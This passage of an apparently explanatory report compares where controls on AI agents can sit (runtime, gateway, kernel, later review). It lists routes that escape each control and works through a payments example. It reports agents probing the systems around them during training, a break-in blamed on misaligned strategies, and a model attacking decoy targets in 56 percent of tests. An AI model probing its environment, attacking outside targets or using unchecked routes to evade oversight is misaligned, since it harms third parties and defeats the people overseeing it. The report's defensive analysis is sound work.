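2. Before each test, they sent an action that the control was supposed to refuse, and continued only if it did.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened.
4. They compared the sensor's record with the control's own log. Each action counted as checked, unchecked, or prevented by a barrier outside the control's rules, such as a network filter.

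The gateway in most of these tests was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was a research system called ActPlane. The table leaves out routes whose result depends on how a company sets up its system.

| Location of the control | Routes it should check (of 15) | Test actions it checked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached by web request | 1 | Only calls to those tools |
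| Gateway for all separate tool programs, with direct network access blocked | 3, with 1 more prevented | 7, with 2 more prevented |
| Runtime's own permission system | 5 | 7 |
| Runtime's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 7 |
| Kernel | 13 | 7 |

The runtime's permission system checked all seven tool calls. It did not check the other eight actions, which wrote files, launched programs, opened network connections or read credentials. Adding a gateway gave the controls more information about some tool calls but did not extend them to any more actions.

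On paper, five routes escape every control outside the kernel:

- actions that the runtime's own code performs directly
- requests to helper programs on the same machine
- scheduled jobs
- background processes that continue after a command has ended
- requests that a tool sends back to the runtime

The list may be too pessimistic for some products. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file tools as a case where the runtime's code acts directly, but developers can attach a check to those tools.

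The kernel control did much worse than a control at that level should. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because ActPlane did not monitor the operations involved. It also failed to load on two other kernel versions the researchers tried, so a company relying on it might lose protection after a routine update.

The runtime and the kernel control missed different actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Blocking direct network access would have prevented the last one. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers but did not test this combination. Their 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for scheduled jobs, background processes and handoffs between agents are predictions.

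Coverage also limits how much harm a check can prevent. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control then made the wrong decision. Suppose harmful actions were spread evenly over the 15 test actions, and a check caught 83 percent of those that reached it, as auto mode did in Anthropic's first test. If seven of the 15 test actions reached the check, it would catch 39 percent of all harmful actions.

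A company can avoid part of this problem by removing routes instead of checking them. If only the gateway has the bank credential, a background script can contact the bank but can't make a payment. This works for outside services that require a credential, but restricting access to files on the agent's own machine requires a sandbox.

### Reasons to keep checks separate or run them later

A company that relies only on its supplier's built-in checks also depends on the supplier to judge which runs need them. OpenAI misjudged which runs needed checks in its own evaluations. A separate check can reduce that dependence if it has its own records and does not simply repeat the supplier's verdict.

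Outside investigators are often only partly independent. METR took no payment for its investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and received more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this influenced its judgement when drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

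A gateway can apply one set of rules to agents from several suppliers. In guardscope's tests, the same gateway design gave the same counts with two runtimes, Pi and OpenClaw. Without a shared gateway, a company that used both would have to write and maintain each rule twice. The company can also change a gateway rule without retraining a model or waiting for a supplier's next release. However, a mistake in a shared rule affects every agent at once, so the company should test each change on recorded actions first.

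Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay its work. That is a small advantage over a fixed rule that takes milliseconds, but a larger one over a second model or a monitor that pauses the work. OpenAI warns that the monitor it built for Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company runs the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive when the agent works unattended, unless the company builds its own way to resume. Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing bill, in OpenAI's estimate, whereas a later review can cover just a sample.

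Reviewers who check runs afterwards can also compare many of them. After the break-in, OpenAI used models to search millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the main model's training runs. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing, which encouraged more of it. A check on a single action would at best have blocked one attempt, without revealing the trend or its cause. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

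Some developers may want built-in checks because failures in real use can become new tests. OpenAI turned one incident into a test by adding decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. Without the product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The comparison is useful, though Astra might have recognised the decoys and could still fail in a new way. But the original incident happened in runs that OpenAI's monitor had not covered, and OpenAI had to reconstruct it afterwards. Turning a failure into a test requires a good record of it, whether checks are built in or added later.

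### One payments agent under four designs

OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security purpose, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. An invented example shows what this could be worth. An agent makes 10,000 payments a month, of which 20 are harmful. Each harmful payment is for $5,000, so the possible loss is $100,000. The company has three options, which it can also combine:

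- A check in the runtime catches 80 percent of the harmful payments that reach it, because it can trace where each account number came from. But 5 percent of payments bypass it, for example because a script sends them.
- A gateway holds the only bank credential, so every payment has to pass through it. It catches only 60 percent of harmful payments because it can't read the conversation.
- A review of bank records the next day identifies 70 percent of harmful payments, and the company recovers half of that money.

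The runtime check and the gateway each wrongly hold 0.5 percent of the harmless payments they receive.

| Design | Monthly loss if 5% of harmful payments bypass the runtime check | Monthly loss if all of them bypass it | Harmless payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check only | $24,000 | $100,000 | 47 |
| Gateway only | $40,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| Next-day review only | $65,000 | $65,000 | 0 |
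| All three | $6,000 | $26,000 | 97 |

The runtime check is the best single option when harmful payments take the usual route, but it doesn't help when they take another. Even with average coverage of 95 percent, it would not stop an attack whose planted instructions told the agent to use the script. The gateway's results do not depend on the route.

Adding the gateway and the review to the runtime check saves about $18,000 a month in the ordinary case. It also causes 50 more false holds, which would cost $500 if releasing each one took $10 of an employee's time, and the company has to pay for the review. At these figures the combined design is clearly worthwhile, but it probably would not be for an agent that issues two-dollar refunds.

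The $6,000 figure assumes that the three checks fail independently, but they may not. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number in the company's records, all three could compare the payment with the same false entry and accept it. If the gateway and the review missed every payment that the runtime had examined and wrongly approved, the loss in the ordinary case would be about $20,000, only slightly less than with the runtime check alone. The company would gain more from giving each check a different source of information than from adding a fourth check that uses the same records.

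The runtime could check that the account number came from a trusted record and that a person approved the exact payee and amount. The gateway could enforce a spending limit and ask the bank whether the account belongs to the named supplier. If either check crashes, the payment should wait, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one. The next-day review could look for patterns across runs, such as five agents that each paid $4,900 to the same new account when the limit for a single payment was $5,000.
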